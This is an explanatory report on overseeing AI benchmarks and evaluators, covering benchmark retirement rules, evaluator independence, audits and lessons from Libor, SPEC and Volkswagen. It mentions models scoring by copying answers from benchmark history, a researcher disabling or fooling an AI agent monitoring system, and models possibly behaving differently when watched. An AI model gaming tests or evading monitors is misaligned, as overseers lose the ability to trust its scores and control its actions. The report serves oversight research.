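| Appeal | Scale or a developer may appeal once, within 21 days, to people who did not take part in the vote. The decision stands in the meantime | Right to appeal and to propose a repair: San Joaquin and colleagues. The limits are illustrative |
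| Successor | The board approves a new test only after it passes the same audit as the old one | Naming an alternative: San Joaquin and colleagues. The audit is illustrative |
| Overlap | Testers run at least five models on both versions for three months | Illustrative |
| Past results | Old scores stay in an archive with their version number and an explanation of the faults | Luccioni and colleagues and San Joaquin and colleagues |

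A user reported the history problem to Scale in 2025. Under these rules, the "under review" label would have appeared by mid-January 2026, more than five weeks before OpenAI recommended the benchmark. The user's report did not concern faulty tasks, so the board would have learned about those only from the random audit. If 30 of the 100 audited tasks were faulty, the true share across the benchmark would probably be between 21% and 39%, and that estimate is precise enough to justify a full check.

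The board would then have two problems that need different remedies. Removing the history and blocking internet access would stop the copying without changing any tasks. The faulty tasks would justify a partial retirement, because most of the benchmark was still sound. The appeals process is meant to allow proposals like Scale's repaired version from September.

That version might have passed the audit and still been a poor successor for ranking the best models, because they solved nearly all of its tasks. The board could approve it for comparing cheaper models and list it as unsuitable for comparing the leading ones. The board might then have no successor for comparing the leading models. The protocol should still let it retire the old test, because requiring a replacement first would keep a broken test in use.

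The overlap period would show whether old scores can be converted to the new scale, though Cursor's experiment suggests they can't. When Cursor blocked copying on the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points and Composer 2.5 lost 20.7. Subtracting the average loss of 17.4 points from every old score would make Opus look about three points worse than it was and Composer about three points better. Evaluators would have to rerun older models or leave their scores in the archive as a record of what developers reported at the time.

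Good deadlines are easy to choose in hindsight. The example also assumes that Scale would have accepted these rules before launch, and nobody could have forced it to.

### How the protocol could fail

Even a fairly accurate trigger would produce many false alarms, because most benchmarks are not seriously compromised at any given time. Suppose 10 out of 100 benchmarks are compromised, and a trigger catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It will flag nine compromised benchmarks and nine sound ones. A trigger should therefore start a review and never retire a benchmark automatically.

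A review also does some damage to a benchmark, so rivals could file weak complaints just to keep it "under review". The organisers could require each complaint to include a demonstration that others can repeat. Wohnig and colleagues propose that PeerBench's contributors and reviewers put down a deposit, which they would lose for misconduct. Requiring a deposit for complaints would discourage frivolous ones, but it might also have discouraged the user who found the flaw in SWE-Bench Pro.

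Appeals can delay a benchmark's retirement. If each takes 60 days and a company may file three in a row, the benchmark can stay in use for another six months, longer than DeepSWE lasted in Artificial Analysis's index. Allowing only one appeal, and keeping the benchmark retired during it, removes most of the incentive to stall, but some benchmarks would then be wrongly out of use for a few weeks. Luccioni and colleagues suggest weighing the harm of continued use when setting the timeline, so a test that might certify a dangerous model as safe should be retired at once, while a chatbot leaderboard can wait.

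A sunset clause shifts the benefit of delay from companies that like a test to companies that dislike it, which can withhold data or dispute the method until the test expires. This is a serious risk for tests of dangerous abilities. The clause could require that, if such a test expires, the safeguards it might have triggered apply until a new test is ready. Companies would then want a replacement quickly, but they would also want an easy one.

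A one-year expiry date would have come too late for many recent coding benchmarks, so expiry dates work better as a backstop than as the main way to identify failing tests.

The board may also fail to agree. Suppose that each of its seven members has an independent 70% chance of judging a benchmark correctly, and compare two voting rules:

| Votes needed to retire | Chance of retiring a compromised benchmark | Chance of retiring a sound one |
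|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 87% | 13% |
| 5 of 7 | 65% | 3% |

The stricter rule protects sound benchmarks but keeps more than a third of the bad ones. It also lets three members block a retirement, so a company would need to influence fewer people to save a test it likes. A simple majority seems better for safety tests, where keeping a bad one can be dangerous. The stricter rule may suit a benchmark that researchers use to track progress over many years. Real board members read the same evidence and may make the same mistakes, so error rates would probably be higher in practice.

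The choice of successor is the least developed part of the proposals. San Joaquin and colleagues ask for a named alternative but set no rule for who may choose it. In the SWE-Bench Pro case, Datacurve, Scale and OpenAI all had a commercial interest in which test people used. Excluding such companies would exclude most of those with the skill to build a good test. Letting them propose successors while others handle the audit and the vote is more practical. Voting separately on retirement and replacement would also help, because members could then retire a bad test without accepting the proposed replacement.

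PeerBench avoids disputes over a single successor, but its contributors could write tests that favor a particular model. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible whenever people write tests after a model appears, and they rely on reviews and penalties to discourage it.

### What anyone has adopted

Organisations have adopted parts of these procedures, often without referring to the proposals. Artificial Analysis publishes a version history for its index, and Scale gave its repaired benchmark a new version number. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and Arena tags some new models "preliminary", but both keep the scores visible. Laws in California and the EU provide for reviews of the computation thresholds they set, but neither threshold expires if nobody acts.

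The dataset procedure has mostly been taken up as advice. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) recommends it to people who maintain data. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes that websites that host datasets give every changed file a new version number and attach a standard report to anything withdrawn. It also notes that withdrawn datasets still appear in peer-reviewed papers, so the check that Luccioni and colleagues wanted from conferences is either missing or not working.

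PeerBench is a working prototype, and BetterBench publishes its ratings of benchmarks on a website. The AI Office is not known to have issued a deprecation list, and no major AI benchmark is known to have a binding expiry date or an independent board that can retire it. Gasser and colleagues write that the institutions now governing AI cannot yet work in the way the paper proposes.

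## Who checks the evaluation bodies?

Most organisations that test advanced AI models answer only to their own managers, their funders or the companies that give them access. Several of the laws meant to change this take effect in 2028 or later. The table shows the position in late 2026:

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can overrule it | What the law makes it publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
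| Company teams | The company | The company | Its executives and board | In California, a transparency report on each new frontier model |
| METR | Donors | Companies, for unreleased models | Nobody can change its conclusions, but companies can redact their unpublished information | Nothing |
| Arena | Investors, and developers that buy its services | Companies, for unreleased models | Its management | Nothing |
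| CAISI | The US government | Companies, by voluntary agreement | The Commerce Department and the White House | Unclear, because the rules for reviewing models before release are not public |
| AISI | The UK government | Companies, by voluntary agreement | Ministers | No specific duty to release results |
| EU AI Office | The EU | EU law | The European Commission and the EU's courts | No general duty to release results |

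METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it does get free use of their products. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that this is another reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Other nonprofits do take company money. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment. It discloses these payments, which never depend on the result.

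One government can interfere with another's evaluators. The US administration stopped American companies from giving AISI early access to their models and did not lift the block until 11 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. In the United States, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies asked President Trump in September to publish the framework under which the government reviews models before release. Until the framework is published, outsiders can't tell what CAISI must do when a model performs badly.

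The EU AI Office is the only outside evaluator in the table with a legal power to demand access. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Draft rules from March 2026 would extend this access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers that run it, and anything the provider's employees can see. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger regulation, welcomed the draft partly because it could prevent long court battles over access.

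*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes judging an evaluator's independence by who controls the computing power, data, money and model access, and by whether the evaluator could publish, repeat and continue its work. In one of its cases, Kenya had access through a joint test of AI agents, but the public record doesn't show how long this would last. METR does better on publication, but it can't repeat a test of an unreleased model unless the company agrees.

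### A standard written by evaluators

In late 2025 a group of evaluators launched the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write it, says it discloses which version of a model it tested, chooses its own methods and controls its own report. Companies see the report first and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential information, but not to hide poor results. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether this affects its conclusions. Under AEF-1, evaluators should also stay out of an assessment if they or their immediate family own shares in the company.

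These rules make it harder to pass off a weak test as a thorough one, but they don't give evaluators any bargaining power. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test its Astra model, but SecureBio got only four. Readers of the disclosure know the test was rushed, but the rush still limited what SecureBio could find. An evaluator can refuse such terms, though the company may then hire one that accepts them.

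### Working inside the company

Embedded assessors usually work in the offices of the company they are assessing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) identifies METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Ordinary tests of the model from outside the company couldn't have revealed these weaknesses.

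An investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research shows why the length of a visit matters. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the two groups planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The groups also said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents affected how they wrote and redacted their report.

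AI companies and evaluators have been negotiating over who controls the publication of evaluators' reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Anthropic's rule gives the least freedom to evaluators new to the company, although they may have the fewest ties to it.

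Its first embedded evaluator, a specialist business of the consulting firm Accenture, has a possible conflict of interest because Accenture also helps Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every three months. The company being assessed could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and would have to respond publicly to the evaluators' recommendations. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government. This would make it harder for a manager to ignore a bad finding. But the company would still choose its evaluators, and nothing in current US law would stop it from ending the arrangement.

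### Auditors and licences

An audit goes further than a test of one model by checking whether a company's safety claims and practices hold up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI staff. The scheme's four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

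At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as the next goal for the leading developers, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's claims and examine risks across the whole company. At level 4, which like level 3 is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

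Under the scheme, each audit would also list the assumptions behind its conclusions. A conclusion would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true, for example after a major update to the model. This would stop a company from advertising an outdated result, but only if someone noticed the change.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US nonprofit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Several people who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that might do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have relevant experience, but they also have an interest in how strict the rules are.

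Some US states have begun to regulate evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list the laws:

| Law | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | Starts a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose findings can help a company in a civil case | Companies take part voluntarily |
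| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Requires large developers of frontier models to have a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No public body approves the auditors |
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Lets the state recognise verifiers that show expertise, independence and documented methods | No company has to use one |
| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | It doesn't specify which risks they should examine |

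Illinois has the strongest requirement, but its audits check compliance with the law's rules, such as the duty to publish a safety framework. A company might therefore pass while relying on a metric that no longer works. An Ohio bill comes closer to addressing this because it would let the state revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete.

In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department. Another federal draft would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Verifiers could then publish unfavourable findings with less fear of being sued, but people harmed by a careless evaluation could no longer sue the verifier.

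Accreditation also raises the question of who checks the accreditor. Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing the work so that no single body both writes and applies the rules. One body would approve verifiers and inspect a sample of their work, but would never test AI itself. Another would settle disputes over access, and a third would handle the money. Most of these bodies don't exist yet. The questions they leave to further research include how the body overseeing verifiers would notice that a verifier's methods had gone out of date.

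### Who pays, and who changes jobs

A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first refused the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen in AI evaluation.

Shopping around among evaluators can raise a company's chance of getting an unsafe model approved, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. If an outsider assigns one evaluator at random, the chance of a wrong approval is 10%. If the company can try all five and publish only the most favourable result, the chance rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

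Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that companies must pay into by law, with fees that vary by company size. The fund's administrator would choose the evaluator and pay for each completed stage of the work, whatever the result. Companies could object to an evaluator only because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess. These rules would prevent companies from shopping for a favorable evaluator, but a company could still weaken an evaluation by withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding.

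An earlier proposal in Tech Policy Press would have companies voluntarily set up a common fund, with the first money coming from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This fund would be quicker to start because it needs no new law. But because companies could stop contributing, they would still have influence over the people they pay.

People can also carry influence from one job to another. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of CAISI, now chairs the AI Evaluator Forum and works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Nothing suggests that he has acted improperly, and the field is so small that such moves are hard to avoid. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

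Financial auditing shows the risk of letting staff move from an inspector to a firm it inspects. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG used the lists to improve its work on those audits beforehand, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI developer could learn test questions in a similar way by hiring from an evaluation body. A cooling-off period reduces this risk, but one that is too long may exclude many of the few people who know how to test advanced models.

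### Libor and the rules for ending a benchmark

Libor was an interest rate used in loans and other financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, a panel of large banks estimated what they would pay to borrow from one another. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. The banks had money at stake in the result, and some traders asked colleagues to submit estimates that would make their trades more profitable. During the 2008 crisis, some banks submitted low figures to look healthier than they were.

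Discarding the extremes didn't prevent this. Suppose 16 banks submit 1.01%, 1.02% and so on up to 1.16%. The middle eight average 1.085%. If the highest bank submits 1.00% instead, the administrator still discards its estimate, but a different eight banks are in the middle and the average falls to 1.075%. This changes the payment on a three-month, $10 billion contract by $250,000.

In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. Under these principles, an administrator should control conflicts of interest, rely on real transactions where possible, publish its method and review it regularly. It should also consult users before important changes, handle complaints and have written plans for ending the benchmark. IOSCO also encourages users to put fallback terms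 in their contracts in case a benchmark disappears.

Those plans mattered when Libor ended. The UK regulator announced in July 2017 that after 2021 it would no longer press banks to contribute. The main US dollar rates continued until June 2023, which gave people almost six years to change their contracts.

Written plans and fallback terms would work for AI too. A law or purchasing contract that names a benchmark could specify what applies if the administrator withdraws it. Separating the administrator from the companies with money at stake would also help, since developers' reported scores for their own models resemble the banks' estimates. But six years is far too long for an AI benchmark. Libor's replacements are also based on market transactions, and no record of everyday use measures an AI model's ability as directly.

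### The World Bank's Doing Business index

A publicly funded evaluator can still face pressure if the governments it ranks also fund it. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments advertised their progress in it. In September 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that senior leaders had pressured staff over China's position in the 2018 edition. Staff changed some of the data, which moved China from 85th to 78th. At the time, the Bank's leaders were seeking support for a capital increase, and China was an important shareholder.

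Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the changes, rejected the findings about her role. By then she led the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her on. The World Bank discontinued the index. A separate panel of academics had criticised the Bank for selling governments advice on how to improve their scores.

An AI evaluator could guard against the same pressure by separating the staff who calculate scores from those who raise money or negotiate access. It could also record every late change to the data, with the reason and the name of the person who requested it. This separation would clearly be useful at Arena, which ranks developers and sells them services, and at a government institute whose ministers want AI companies to invest in the country.

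The World Bank could stop publishing *Doing Business* in 2021 and not release a replacement until 2024, but regulators can't go three years without a test of dangerous AI abilities. Outsiders could also check *Doing Business* against a country's published laws, whereas they can't examine an unreleased model.

### SPEC and its rules against special tuning

Rivals can check one another if they follow the same rules and can see enough of each other's work. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit consortium that computer makers helped set up in 1988, measures how fast computers run a set of real programs. Companies usually test their own machines, and a committee that includes their competitors reviews the results before SPEC publishes them.

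Makers have tuned their products to the tests from the beginning. Compilers, which turn programs into instructions for a computer, became so good at matrix300, a program in the 1989 suite, that its score meant little. SPEC left matrix300 out of the 1992 suite and has since replaced the whole suite several times, announcing a date after which it stops accepting results for the old one.

SPEC allows a company to improve its compiler in response to the tests only if the improvement also helps other programs. In early 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results for Intel-based computers as non-compliant. It had found that Intel's compiler applied a change that relied on prior knowledge of one test program's code and data and was of little use elsewhere. The results stayed online with a notice explaining the decision.

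SPEC also separates "base" results, which use the same compiler settings for all programs in a given language, from "peak" results, for which a company can tune each program separately. AI evaluators could do the same, reporting one score from a standard harness and another from the developer's own. They could also use SPEC's rule on general improvements as a test for gaming.

The rule is much harder to enforce for AI. Engineers can run a compiler on other programs and inspect what it produces, but evaluators usually can't inspect a model's training data. SPEC's reviewers can also share a good deal with one another without revealing how to build a rival's chip, while a full review of a model's training might reveal how to copy the model.

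### Volkswagen and testing on the road

Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests, but it couldn't hide the cars' emissions when researchers measured them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. The results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

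The researchers could show the discrepancy but had no power to make Volkswagen explain it. US regulators forced an explanation by refusing to approve the next year's diesel models, and the company admitted the cheating in September 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency then told carmakers that it would add tests in normal driving conditions, without revealing exactly what they would be. The EU had already been preparing road tests, and made them compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because road measurements are less precise.

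The equivalent for AI is to measure models in real use and compare the results with their test scores. A NIST report from March 2026, cited in Issues in Science and Technology, found this kind of monitoring underdeveloped compared with testing before release. Unannounced checks on public products would make it harder for a developer to run a special version during an evaluation, as Meta did on Arena.

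However, the researchers could obtain the cars without Volkswagen's permission and knew exactly what to measure. AI companies control access to many of their models and can change a model after someone has tested it. Records of real use contain private conversations and often don't show whether an answer was right. Even in real use, a capable model might behave differently if it suspects that someone is watching.

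### One overseer or several

A single strong overseer can demand access from every company, compare them by the same rules and limit the number of people who see their secrets. But if a company or government gains influence over it, there may be nobody else who can object. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report had no equally prominent rival whose figures would have exposed the change to China's rank.

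Issues in Science and Technology recommends using several evaluators with different incentives to protect against capture. This improves safety if companies can't choose among the verdicts, but reduces it if they can. In the example with five evaluators, a company that can hide unfavourable results gets an unsafe model approved 41% of the time. If all five must publish and the majority decides, this falls to about 1%.

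The assumption that evaluators' errors are independent is also generous. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found many evaluators share social circles and views about risk with AI company staff.

The Volkswagen case suggests dividing the powers. One public authority can guarantee access, require evaluators to register each test in advance and ensure that every result is published. Separate organisations, with different funding and methods, can do the testing. Evaluators would then have legal backing, and the authority would have less opportunity to suppress an inconvenient result. The authority would remain open to political pressure, so it would need to publish reasons for its decisions that courts can review.

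### Secret tests and public scrutiny

Keeping test questions secret prevents contamination and keeps dangerous questions about weapons out of circulation. SecureBio shares one set of tasks with nobody and checks whether models do worse on that set than on its other tasks. It gives companies only summary scores, so they can't work out which tasks to practise. But secrecy also hides an evaluator's mistakes. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its public tasks.

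Evaluators can disclose much about a test without releasing its questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that readers need to know what a test measures, how the evaluator ran it and why the method suits the purpose. AISI describes the Canadian approach as maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold details that could help someone cause harm or contaminate the test.

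A second evaluator can check the hidden part of a test. If it examines 100 randomly chosen tasks from a large secret test and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the tasks are faulty. The public needs to see only the result and the method. The second evaluator must choose the tasks, because the test's owner could pick the good ones. The owner can also publish the harmless questions once the test is retired, as in PeerBench.

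This works less well for governments, which may classify the whole test. An inspector from another part of the same government could still check a classified test, but readers would have to trust both the inspector and the testers. That may be acceptable for a test about biological weapons, but it is harder to justify for a test of general coding ability, where a leaked question can be replaced.

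### The cost of oversight

More oversight costs money and takes up skilled staff's time, which large companies can bear more easily. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year and 25% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Established companies might welcome expensive rules that keep out new competitors. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedded assessments can slow or displace other work.

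The usual reply is to make the duties depend on size and risk. Illinois requires only large frontier developers to be audited, and Kalkar and colleagues propose lower fees for smaller companies. They also argue that many AI products need no outside verification, and that the same model might need it for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. Standard contracts and shared testing tools would reduce the cost further. Credible evaluations can also help a newcomer by giving buyers who don't know the company a reason to trust its product.

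This answers most of the objection for small companies with low-risk products, but it doesn't help a small company that builds a dangerous model. Exempting that company would leave the danger unchecked, so paying part of the evaluation bill with public money is easier to justify than skipping the evaluation.

Oversight can also favour established evaluators. If a licence requires a long record and an expensive security system, only organisations that already work with the leading companies may qualify. Kalkar and colleagues propose matching the paperwork to an evaluator's size, rotating assignments among qualified organisations and setting aside grants for new ones. Small evaluators would still need security good enough to protect a leading company's secrets, which isn't much cheaper for a small organisation than for a large one.
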